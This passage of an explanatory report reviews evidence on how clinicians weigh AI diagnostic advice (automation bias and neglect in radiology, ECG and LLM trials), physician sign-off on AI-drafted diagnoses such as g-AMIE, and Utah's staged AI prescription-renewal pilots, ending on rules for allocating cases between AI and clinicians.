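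| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice, so part of each gap may reflect the benefit of correct suggestions. Two other experiments found that wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice made a right decision much more likely, while incorrect advice made participants less accurate than they were without AI. According to Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) in *AI Consilium*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) found that systematically biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy on written cases.

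A drop in accuracy after wrong advice doesn't prove automation bias, however. If an AI is right 95% of the time on cases where a clinician would be right 70% of the time, she should usually follow its advice, even though it will sometimes lead her to the wrong answer. In these experiments, the advice was wrong far more often than participants had reason to expect. We therefore can't tell from them whether clinicians give too much weight to a good system, only how much a bad one can reduce the accuracy of clinicians who trust it.

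### What 227 radiologists did with AI predictions

To answer that question, researchers need to know how much weight clinicians should have given the AI's predictions, which Agarwal and colleagues designed their experiment to measure. They recruited 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist read some X-rays with no other information, some with the AI's estimated probability of each disease, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. Most of these diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

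The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. It scored 0.85 for separating diseased from healthy patients, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A formula that best combined the radiologist's unaided estimate with the AI's would have scored 0.88, so the radiologists had some information that the AI lacked.

Seeing the AI's predictions cut the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%. But it did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, and it made them about 4% slower. The clinical history, which the AI didn't have, reduced their average error by 4%.

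The average combines gains and losses that cancelled out. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, but hurt when the AI gave a middling probability. They also helped radiologists who were unsure, but made those who were already confident that the patient didn't have the disease less accurate.

The equation fit best with b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, which indicates strong automation neglect. With those weights, the radiologist in the example above would raise her estimate from 20% to only 34%, when it should reach 67%. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also finds automation neglect in its own experiment, where people kept relying on their first assessment even though the AI was often more accurate.

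Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists made a second error besides neglect. They treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same X-ray. This error may explain why the predictions sometimes did harm. Neglect alone cannot, because someone who gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction.

Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients, and a radiologist sees a vague shadow that leads her to estimate a 50% chance. The AI then reports 30%. Compared with the 10% base rate, 30% looks like evidence of disease, so she raises her estimate. But the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow, which she has already counted. If the AI usually gives a higher probability when such a shadow is disease, its 30% is a reason to lower her estimate. This account fits the data, in which AI predictions between 20% and 60% raised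 the radiologists' estimates on average, when correct reasoning would have lowered them.

The experiment used past cases and an academic algorithm published in 2019, and the answers didn't affect any patient's care. Newer software would make fewer mistakes, but radiologists would still need to learn how to weigh its output. Paying some participants for accuracy made no significant difference, so lack of effort is an unlikely explanation for the results.

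### Wrong advice from a language model

A language model gives advice as fluent text, often with reasons, instead of a bare probability. *Augmentation or erosion* says such text plausibly makes automation bias more likely, but reports finding no study that tested this directly.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a trial in Pakistan that tested whether training protects physicians from a model's mistakes. The 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included instruction on evaluating AI output critically. In the summer of 2025, they diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

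NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The error-free group chose the right leading diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the other group. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

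The group given flawed recommendations also received three sound ones, so the loss on the cases with errors was probably larger than the average suggests. However, a useful system would be wrong much less than half the time. The trial had no group without AI, so it is unclear whether physicians given flawed recommendations did worse than they would have without any.

A clinician can show both automation bias and automation neglect. If she can't tell good advice from bad, she may give all of it about the same moderate weight. Her diagnoses then improve too little when the AI is right and get worse when it is wrong. Telling her to trust the AI more, or less, would reduce one error and increase the other.

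Clinicians who use language models still do better on average than clinicians who don't. Bokov and colleagues describe two meta-analyses from 2026, by Wang and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, which found that assisted clinicians did better on several diagnostic measures. The size of the benefit varied between models, study designs and types of case. Many of the studies had a high risk of bias, and studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished, which would make the average benefit look too large.

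Evidence that clinicians working with AI do better than the AI alone is much weaker. In the trial by Everett and colleagues described earlier, physicians improved with AI but did no better than the AI alone. Bokov and colleagues report a similar result from a 2025 trial by Goh's group on decisions about patient care. Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher and took longer than those without it, but did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. However, written cases tend to favour the model because someone has already collected the facts.

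### Five years of lung scans

Experiments last hours, so they reveal little about how clinicians treat AI after years of working with it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed radiologists at a large US academic health system before and after it introduced software to detect blood clots in the lungs. The data cover 117,063 CT scans of patients with suspected clots, signed by 389 radiologists between 2012 and 2024. Eight sites adopted the software at different times between August 2019 and July 2022. The figures on agreement come from the 53,880 scans for which the researchers had the AI's output.

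The software moved flagged scans to the top of the queue and showed an orange alert with a heat map over the suspected clot. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after she had opened the scan, so the software rarely worked as triage and mostly assisted her while she was reading.

Radiologists agreed with the AI on 84% of the scans it flagged for clots and 97% of those it didn't. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept the AI's negative findings more readily than its positive ones. But the gap may largely reflect how rare clots are. Suppose one patient in ten has a clot, and a radiologist and the AI each detect 90% of clots and correctly clear 98% of other scans. If their errors were unrelated, the radiologist would agree with 75% of the AI's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones, even without seeing its output. In the study, the two kinds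 of disagreement were about equally common, with only the AI reporting a clot in 1.7% of scans and only the radiologist in 1.6%.

Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive findings in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They disagreed with 2% to 3% of its negative findings throughout.

Radiologists differed widely in how often they rejected the AI's positive findings. Some rejected half even after five years, while others accepted nearly all. Chance exaggerates these extremes, because the median radiologist read only 5.4 of these scans a month and would have seen about seven positive findings a year. Women rejected 11.6% of positive findings on average and men 18.0%. Years of experience made no clear difference.

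The researchers also tracked how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's alerts to inspect them. Radiologists who inspected about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of the AI's positive findings, compared with 81% for both those who rarely inspected alerts and those who inspected them most. The researchers suggest that radiologists who rarely inspected alerts bypassed the AI, while those who inspected them most examined its evidence and found reasons to reject it. If so, the same rejection rate can result from ignoring the software or from checking it carefully.

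Radiologists diagnosed clots in 10.1% of scans before the AI and 10.3% after. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis also barely changed, from 3.6 hours to 3.7. But the number of these scans the average radiologist read each month nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4. The AI could have made radiologists more productive, but the increase could also reflect staffing changes, since 309 radiologists signed scans in the earlier period and 187 in the later one.

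Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged. This is accurate for deaths within a year, which were 11.7% before and 11.8% after, but deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, a larger increase than chance would easily explain. The increase doesn't show that the AI harmed patients, because the patients also changed. The emergency department's share of scans rose from 56% to 75%, and the later period included the Covid-19 pandemic. The mortality figures aren't adjusted for such differences, so they are weak evidence of either safety or harm.

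### Learning or growing deference?

Radiologists may have rejected fewer of the AI's positive findings because they learned from experience which ones were right, or because they checked less carefully and deferred to the AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also suggest that hospitals' incentives, such as fear of liability for a missed clot, may have encouraged them to agree with the AI.

The rejection rate alone can't distinguish these explanations. In an invented example, the AI flags 100 scans, 88 with a real clot and 12 without:

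| | False alarms rejected (of 12) | Real clots rejected (of 88) | Total rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Second year, after learning | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Second year, after growing deference | 4 | 8 | 12 |

After learning, radiologists still catch most of the false alarms but miss far fewer clots. If they instead become more deferential, they reject fewer of the AI's alerts, whether false or correct. Their total errors still fall from 22 to 16 because the AI is usually right, but the number of patients wrongly diagnosed with a clot rises from two to eight. Those patients may take blood thinners, which can cause dangerous bleeding.

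The missing information is which of the AI's findings were correct. A panel of experts could re-read a random sample of flagged scans from each year without seeing the AI's or the original radiologist's conclusions. If radiologists rejected fewer real clots over time but just as many false alarms, that would suggest learning. A hospital could also hide the AI's output on a random sample of scans and compare the radiologists' unaided readings with the panel's. If their unaided readings had become worse, deference would be a more likely explanation. Records of how long radiologists looked at flagged scans would also help, although experienced readers may be both faster and more accurate.

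The study's follow-up scans provide only weak evidence. Among the 26 patients who had another scan within 30 days after a radiologist had rejected the AI's positive finding, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot on the second scan in 65% and both found one in 31%. The group was small and included only patients whose doctors had a reason to scan them again, and a clot on the second scan may have formed after the first.

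The software could also have changed. Its makers improved the interface during the study, although its core functions stayed the same. If the AI had continued to flag about 10.7% of scans, the fall in rejections would have added about two diagnoses per 100 scans between the first and second years. The researchers saw no clear change in the diagnosis rate, but it varied between 7% and 14% from month to month, so a rise of that size could have gone unnoticed. Counting the AI's flags in each year would show whether it had begun to raise fewer false alarms.

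Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues plan to estimate the software's effect on diagnostic skill, using its staggered introduction and the near-random assignment of patients to radiologists. They also have data on blood thinners and bleeding, which they could use to detect harm from wrongly accepted findings.

### Can better design help clinicians choose?

Explanations could let clinicians check the AI's reasons, but an explanation helps only if it looks less convincing when the AI is wrong. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from biased recommendations. Bokov and colleagues also describe a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with its diagnoses, although the explanations contained significant errors. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin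 cancer diagnostics* (Ocker-Serger, Livingstone and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study in which adding explanations to AI support raised clinicians' confidence by 12.3% and their trust in the system by 17.5%, but did not improve their accuracy.

A confidence score addresses the clinician's problem more directly, by signaling when to be suspicious of the AI's advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, who could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six written cases. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and a traffic-light confidence signal for each case, based on the average rating that three other language models gave the recommendation. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than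 the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is the most encouraging result for any of these remedies, but the trial tested the two kinds of information together, so it is unclear which one helped. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to spot than mistakes a model makes on its own. If several models share a misconception, the traffic light will be green and the physician will get no warning of the error.

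Clinicians also need the AI's confidence in a form they can use. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, which already show how confident it is, but uncertain probabilities made the radiologists less accurate. ConfiDx helped experts recognise and explain uncertainty but did not make their diagnoses substantially more accurate.

Training has had mixed results. Physicians in Pakistan still followed wrong advice after a 20-hour course. The course may have reduced the harm, but there was no untrained group for comparison. Agarwal and colleagues showed their participants the AI's performance figures and 50 example cases before the experiment, and still found automation neglect. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent studies suggesting that language models help more when clinicians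 have had AI training. General training may teach clinicians how to use a model without teaching them when it is wrong. To learn that, they would need feedback on their own cases, especially those where they disagreed with the AI.

Another option is to show the AI's output only when it is likely to help. Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest showing predictions when the AI is confident that a disease is absent and hiding them when it is uncertain. This would avoid much of the harm without requiring radiologists to reason differently. However, the researchers did not test such a display, and radiologists would soon learn that a missing prediction meant the AI was uncertain, which they might then treat as a sign of disease. When the AI was confident that a disease was absent, it was also more accurate alone than with a radiologist, which raises the question of whether those cases need a radiologist.

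### Who gains most

Less experienced clinicians have more room to improve, and they usually gain most from using AI to diagnose skin cancer. Ocker-Serger and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which AI raised the accuracy of non-expert physicians from 43.8% to 53.9%. Trainees from outside dermatology were 54.7% accurate with AI and 30.7% accurate without it. In a study of real patients, physicians' accuracy rose from 74.1% to 86.4% with AI, and the less experienced dermatologists improved most.

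The radiology evidence is less clear. Agarwal and colleagues found that 48% of the radiologists in their study became more accurate with AI, but neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones would. They cite a 2026 study by Martin in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more. This makes sense if the hard part is deciding when to follow the AI. A radiologist who knows which kinds of case she tends to get wrong can defer to the AI on those and trust her own judgement on the rest.

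Dratsch and colleagues found that inexperienced clinicians also lose most when the AI is wrong. If those results held at any error rate, inexperienced radiologists would rate 77% of mammograms correctly with an AI that is right 95% of the time, and very experienced ones 80%. With an AI that is right only 70% of the time, the figures would be 62% and 71%. A clinic staffed mainly by junior clinicians therefore has the most to gain from a good system, but also the strongest reason to check the system's accuracy on its own patients first.

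## AI makes the diagnosis and a clinician approves it

In ratification, a clinician reviews the AI's finished diagnosis before it takes effect, so she still has to recognize when the AI is wrong. Hospitals have used one such arrangement, the computer-read electrocardiogram, for decades.

### Computer-read electrocardiograms

Many electrocardiograph machines print an interpretation, such as "atrial fibrillation", above the tracing. A physician then confirms or corrects it, a step called *over-reading*. She has the same tracing the computer analysed, so she can check every part of its answer.

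Physicians don't always catch the computer's mistakes. Bogun and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, reviewed 2,298 ECG tracings on which the computer had reported atrial fibrillation. The computer was wrong on 442 of them, from 382 patients. For 92 of these patients, or 24%, the physician who ordered the test left the error uncorrected. Some patients received unnecessary tests, and 39 received inappropriate treatment such as blood thinners or drugs to control heart rhythm. The study covered only tracings that the computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation, so it doesn't show how often the computer and the physician both missed the condition.

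The printed interpretation may cause some of these errors. In *Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error*, Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti (2003) had 30 medical residents read tracings with and without the computer's interpretation. Seeing a correct interpretation raised the share of findings that residents read correctly from 53% to 68%. When the interpretation was wrong, residents made the same mistake 35% of the time without seeing it and 68% of the time when they saw it. Their accuracy across all tracings still rose, from 49% to 55%.

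### Drafted reports and stroke alerts

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied AI-drafted X-ray reports in daily use at a US health system. Reports took an average of 160 seconds with a draft and 189 without one, across 11,980 X-rays in each group. Colleagues who reviewed 800 of the cases found no difference in accuracy, but a sample of that size could easily miss a rare, serious error.

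The time saving was much larger in the Singapore experiment described earlier, but the times alone don't show whether it came from less typing or less looking.

False findings in a draft are easier to catch than omissions. The radiologist can check a fracture the draft describes by looking at the bone it names, but she will find a fracture it omits only if she examines the whole image.

Stroke teams check an AI's finding under more time pressure. In *Transforming medical diagnosis*, D'Adderio describes how software analyses a brain scan as soon as it is taken and sends possible diagnoses to the whole team. Doctors used to examine the patient, order scans and build up to a diagnosis, but now they start from the AI's suggestion and work backwards to verify it in several steps. Several specialists can review the case at the same time, and they may catch mistakes that a single reader would miss.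 But their judgements are not independent, because they have all seen the same alert.

If the software misses a blocked artery, the team gets no alert to verify, and someone has to find the blockage by reading the scan in the usual way.

### Consultations led by AI

An AI system can also gather the information it bases its diagnosis on. *This medical startup uses LLMs to run appointments and make diagnoses* (Huckins, 2025, MIT Technology Review) describes Akido Labs, which runs clinics in southern California. A medical assistant sits with the patient and asks questions suggested by the company's software, ScopeAI. The software then produces a list of likely diagnoses and a treatment plan. A doctor later reviews both and approves or corrects them.

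Akido's chief executive told Huckins that its doctors could see four to five times as many patients this way. Before using ScopeAI in a new specialty, the company tests it on past cases to check that its top three suggestions include the correct diagnosis at least 92% of the time. The suggestions could still omit the correct diagnosis for up to 80 patients in every 1,000, and the doctor would then have to think of it herself. Akido had not compared ScopeAI appointments with ordinary ones, so it is unclear whether patients do better or worse with ScopeAI.

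### The g-AMIE study

Google researchers have tested a similar arrangement in much more detail, though with actors instead of patients. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapted AMIE, an AI system that interviews patients by text. Their version, g-AMIE, has guardrails that stop it from giving patients a diagnosis or personal advice, both of which a licensed physician has to authorise.

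The system works in stages:

1. It takes a history and forms a preliminary list of possible diagnoses.
2. It asks further questions to distinguish between them.
3. It summarises what the patient has told it and asks whether the summary is right.
4. It writes a medical note with its diagnoses and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

A separate program checks every reply for medical advice and rewrites the reply if necessary. The physician later opens the case in an interface that shows the full transcript, the note and the draft message. She can edit the note and the message, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

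Vedadi and colleagues wrote 60 scenarios, and actors played each one three times, once with g-AMIE as the interviewer, once with a primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The 20 primary care physicians had only a few years of independent practice, and the other group consisted of ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers were barred from giving advice and wrote the same kind of note and message. Twenty physicians with more experience, a median of 12 years in practice, then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview. Other physicians rated the results.

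| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews free of individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

An AI grader scored the leading diagnoses, but physicians' ratings of diagnostic quality also favoured g-AMIE. The AI covered 64% of the "red flag" symptoms that a careful interviewer should ask about, compared with 40% and 52% in the two human groups. Patient actors also preferred it, including on empathy and listening.

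Management plans were weaker. According to the AI grader, g-AMIE's plans included only 38.5% of the recommended next steps, slightly more than the 33% and 34% in the human groups. g-AMIE was particularly good at suggesting investigations, while the nurse practitioners and physician assistants were better at arranging follow-up.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took slightly longer than reviewing one from the human groups, probably because g-AMIE's notes were wordier. It still took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. But typing to a patient is slower than talking, so the time saved compared with an ordinary visit could be smaller.

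On average, the reviewers judged that 40% of the sections needed edits that were likely to matter clinically. They often shortened g-AMIE's notes, for example by deleting its reasons for the list of diagnoses. In all three groups, they added advice to send the patient for more urgent care and removed invented details.

These edits improved g-AMIE's list of diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios (6.7%) and made it worse in 13 (21.7%). Edits improved the primary care physicians' lists in 20% of scenarios and those of the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 16.7%. A strong draft is harder to improve than a weak one and easier to make worse. The independent physicians rated the reviewers' final decision favourably in only half of the g-AMIE cases. Their usual complaint was that the reviewer had not edited the note appropriately.

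Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates clinicians, because few of them are used to interviewing patients by text, and even fewer to withholding advice while they do it. The study had no group of physicians who consulted in their usual way, so it doesn't show that g-AMIE with a reviewer is better than ordinary care. Because the reviewers didn't know which drafts came from an AI, it also can't show whether they would trust a draft more or less if it were labelled as AI-written. The patients were actors following a script, so the results can't show what happens to real patients after a wrong diagnosis.

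### Does a signature protect the patient?

Sign-off is a safeguard only if the clinician can see the evidence, has time to examine it, recognises the AI's errors, and can refuse to approve. If any one of these conditions fails, she may sign off on a wrong diagnosis.

The reviewing clinician's access to the evidence depends on the kind of case. A radiologist reviewing a drafted report has the image, and a physician reviewing an electrocardiogram has the tracing. A physician reviewing an interview has only the answers to the questions the AI asked. In the g-AMIE study, more than a third of the red-flag symptoms never came up. A careful reviewer could notice a missing question and ask for a follow-up, but she couldn't learn the patient's answer from the transcript. She also couldn't see whether the patient looked pale or was short of breath.

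Careful review takes clinicians' time, which AI is meant to save. If Akido's doctors work the same hours and see four to five times as many patients, each patient gets 20% to 25% as much of a doctor's time as in an ordinary visit. Reviewers in the g-AMIE study spent about 60% as long as a text consultation takes, and still often edited badly. A clinic could measure review time by recording how long clinicians have the transcript or image open before they approve the diagnosis.

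The evidence on whether clinicians recognise errors is mixed. In the electrocardiogram study, physicians corrected the computer's mistake for about three-quarters of the affected patients, so their review was useful but far from reliable. The residents' results suggest that an error is harder to notice when the wrong answer is already on the page, which is an example of automation bias. Planted errors also misled the physicians trained in AI in the Pakistani trial described earlier.

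Refusing was easy in the g-AMIE study because reviewers only had to choose a follow-up consultation instead of sending the message, and no real patient had to wait for it. They refused in 6.7% of cases. In a clinic, refusing uses an appointment and delays treatment, and it is harder still if the employer counts approvals per hour. A low refusal rate could therefore mean that the AI is good or that refusing is difficult.

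The electrocardiogram example comes closest so far to meeting all four premises, because the evidence is complete and quick to read. Even so, about a quarter of the affected patients were left with the wrong diagnosis.

### When review removes errors and when it adds them

A clinician who catches some of the AI's errors can still make the final diagnoses less accurate, because she also changes some correct diagnoses. Suppose an AI diagnoses 1,000 patients, and the reviewing clinician corrects 40% of its errors but makes 2% of its correct diagnoses wrong.

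| | AI errs in 100 cases | AI errs in 20 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the clinician corrects | 40 | 8 |
| Errors she leaves | 60 | 12 |
| Correct answers she spoils | 18 | about 20 |
| Errors after review | 78 | about 32 |

The clinician's review reduces the weaker AI's errors from 100 to 78, but the same clinician increases the stronger AI's errors from 20 to about 32, because there are few errors to correct and many correct answers to wrongly change.

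If *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that she corrects and *s* the share of its correct answers that she spoils, then:

error rate after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × s

Review reduces the number of errors only when:

e > s ÷ (s + c)

In this example, the clinician reduces errors overall only if the AI is wrong more often than the break-even rate of 0.02 ÷ 0.42, or about 4.8%. Below that rate, she adds more errors than she corrects. This may have happened with g-AMIE, where edits worsened three times as many lists of diagnoses as they improved.

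Both *c* and *s* will probably change as the AI improves. The remaining errors may be harder to see, and a clinician who rarely finds one may stop looking carefully, so *c* could fall. She may also change fewer answers, so *s* could fall. If she spoiled only 0.5% of correct answers and still corrected 40% of errors, the break-even point would drop to 1.2%, and review would help with either AI in the table.

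A clinic could try to lower *s* by having a colleague check the clinician's changes. With the stronger AI, the clinician corrects eight wrong answers and changes about 20 correct ones to wrong ones, so the colleague would have to review roughly 28 cases in 1,000. That is little extra work, but it would not catch the 12 errors that the clinician approved.

Counting errors also gives a missed heart attack the same weight as an unnecessary blood test. With the stronger AI, review is still worthwhile if the eight errors she corrects are, on average, more than about two and a half times as harmful as the 20 she introduces. This is plausible if she mostly catches dangerous conditions that the AI missed and the errors she introduces mostly lead to needless tests. If she sometimes rejects the AI's correct diagnosis of a dangerous condition, review could do even more harm than the count suggests.

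A hospital can't learn *c* and *s* from how often clinicians change the AI's answers. As with the lung scans in the previous section, it would need experts to judge a sample of cases independently and would have to keep the AI's original drafts for comparison.

### Withdrawing review in stages

If an AI becomes accurate enough that review causes more harm than it prevents, a clinic might want to stop reviewing every case. Utah has a plan to do this in stages for prescription renewals. A renewal isn't a diagnosis, because a clinician has already identified the condition and chosen the drug, and the AI judges whether the drug is still suitable. Utah has since begun to use the same stages for diagnosis.

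*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, January 2026) describes a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label or bottle, and the software checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in her health. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but cannot change the dose, start a new drug or renew a controlled substance. Complicated cases go to a physician.

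Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000, a physician reviews each renewal after it has gone out.
- From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

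Physicians approve the AI's decisions before they take effect only in the first phase. In the second, physicians review decisions afterward, so they can only limit the harm from an error or detect a pattern of errors. In the third, physicians never review most renewals.

The state later tightened the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can move to the second phase, and the office must still approve the move. This is a substantial improvement, because 250 renewals spread evenly across Doctronic's list of about 190 drugs would have given little more than one per drug. Physicians could also have reviewed 250 renewals of blood pressure tablets alone and learned almost nothing about blood thinners.

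Even a review of 250 cases per group can miss rare errors. If physicians found no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. An error that occurs once in 1,000 renewals has a 22% chance of appearing among the first 250.

### What the Utah reviewers found

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI passed the other 28% to a physician, TechTarget reports. At these rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests, and physicians would not agree with about 65 of them. In the second phase, those 65 would have reached the pharmacy before a physician saw them.

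Some of the 65 disagreements may be ordinary variation between physicians rather than errors. The state's slides for its medical board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, report that the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. An early status report, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, says that Doctronic rated the risk in its disagreement cases as none, minor or minor to moderate. At that point, no serious safety incidents had been reported, but there was also no firm evidence of benefit. A separate team that tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses.

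The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent evaluation. Such an evaluation would be more informative if some physicians judged the requests without seeing the AI's recommendation. Otherwise, a high agreement rate could be partly due to reviewers following the AI.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set a much higher standard for a later pilot, in which Legion Health's AI renews certain psychiatric drugs. Agreement must exceed 98% over the first 250 requests and 99% over the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short. But a strict target also gives the company a reason to want fewer disagreements, and its physicians could produce that result by approving doubtful cases. Outside reviewers would reduce this pressure.

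### The dispute over the pilot

The head of Utah's medical licensing board told AP that he and his colleagues had learned of the pilot from the news (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). In a letter of 20 April signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The state refused, arguing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician was still reviewing every renewal.

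That answer covers only the first phase, but the board was mostly concerned about what comes after it. Its head, family physician Alan Smith, pointed to blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. "Just because something was prescribed before does not mean it's appropriate now," he said. The state has removed some drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. In July 2026, physicians were still reviewing every renewal, though Doctronic expected to move to automatic renewals soon.

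The dispute also concerns what the reviewing physician can see. She has the patient's answers and the pharmacy data, but may not have the records of the doctor who prescribed the drug. If an ulcer appears only in the hospital's records and the patient doesn't mention it, neither the AI nor a careful reviewer can take it into account. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to the prescribing doctor's records, and the slides for the board list better record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

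Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a summary of an article in JAMA Health Forum, raises two further problems. First, the system launched with little evidence on its performance. Doctronic had compared its AI's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of clinicians in 500 telehealth visits, but deciding on renewals is a different task. Second, physicians use an expiring prescription as a reason to see the patient, and may then find another health problem. Even a correct automatic renewal can remove that opportunity. The agreement reduces this risk by requiring a visit with a clinician after a certain number of renewals.

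### From renewals to new prescriptions

AI in Utah can now also start a prescription, though only in narrow circumstances. In October 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review. In one, the state has authorised Nolla Health's software to diagnose and treat mild acne. This counts as diagnosis because no clinician has assessed the acne beforehand.

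The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans her face from five angles. Within about 15 minutes, the software produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. It can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, and it must block or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who have severe acne.

ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages of Nolla's program. Two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, the software prescribes directly for up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews each case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, physicians check a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or a referral to a physician. To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious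 adverse events and the state's written approval.

Two reviewers make the first stage stronger than Doctronic's, but both are judging a prescription the AI has already written. The physicians also depend on the quality of the photographs, and a rash that resembles acne may be hard to recognise without examining the skin.

A system that sometimes causes serious harm could still meet the target of no serious adverse events. If 500 patients have none, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or about one patient in 170. The state can reasonably accept that uncertainty for creams that rarely do serious harm. But if an AI were diagnosing chest pain, a stage of the same size could end without a missed heart attack even if the system would go on to miss several in every 1,000 patients.

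## Sharing cases out between AI and clinicians

Utah's pilots relax physicians' review for all of a system's patients at once, after enough cases have gone well. A clinic could instead decide case by case through *case allocation*, a rule that assigns each case to the AI, a clinician or both. The rule determines whose judgement to rely on, so the clinician doesn't have to work out for each patient whether to trust the AI.

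### When a case should go to the AI alone

In principle, a case should go to the AI alone when:

expected harm if the AI decides < expected harm if the clinician decides + cost of the clinician's time

Expected harm is the chance of each kind of error multiplied by its severity. In an invented example, a needless recall counts as 1 unit of harm, a missed cancer as 100, and the time a radiologist spends on one mammogram as 0.02. The AI would close all the mammograms below as normal. The radiologist would miss half the cancers among them, because these tumours are faint, and would recall 1% of the healthy women.

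| Chance of cancer | Harm if the AI closes the case | Harm if the radiologist reads it | Radiologist's harm plus time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.055 |
| 1 in 500 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

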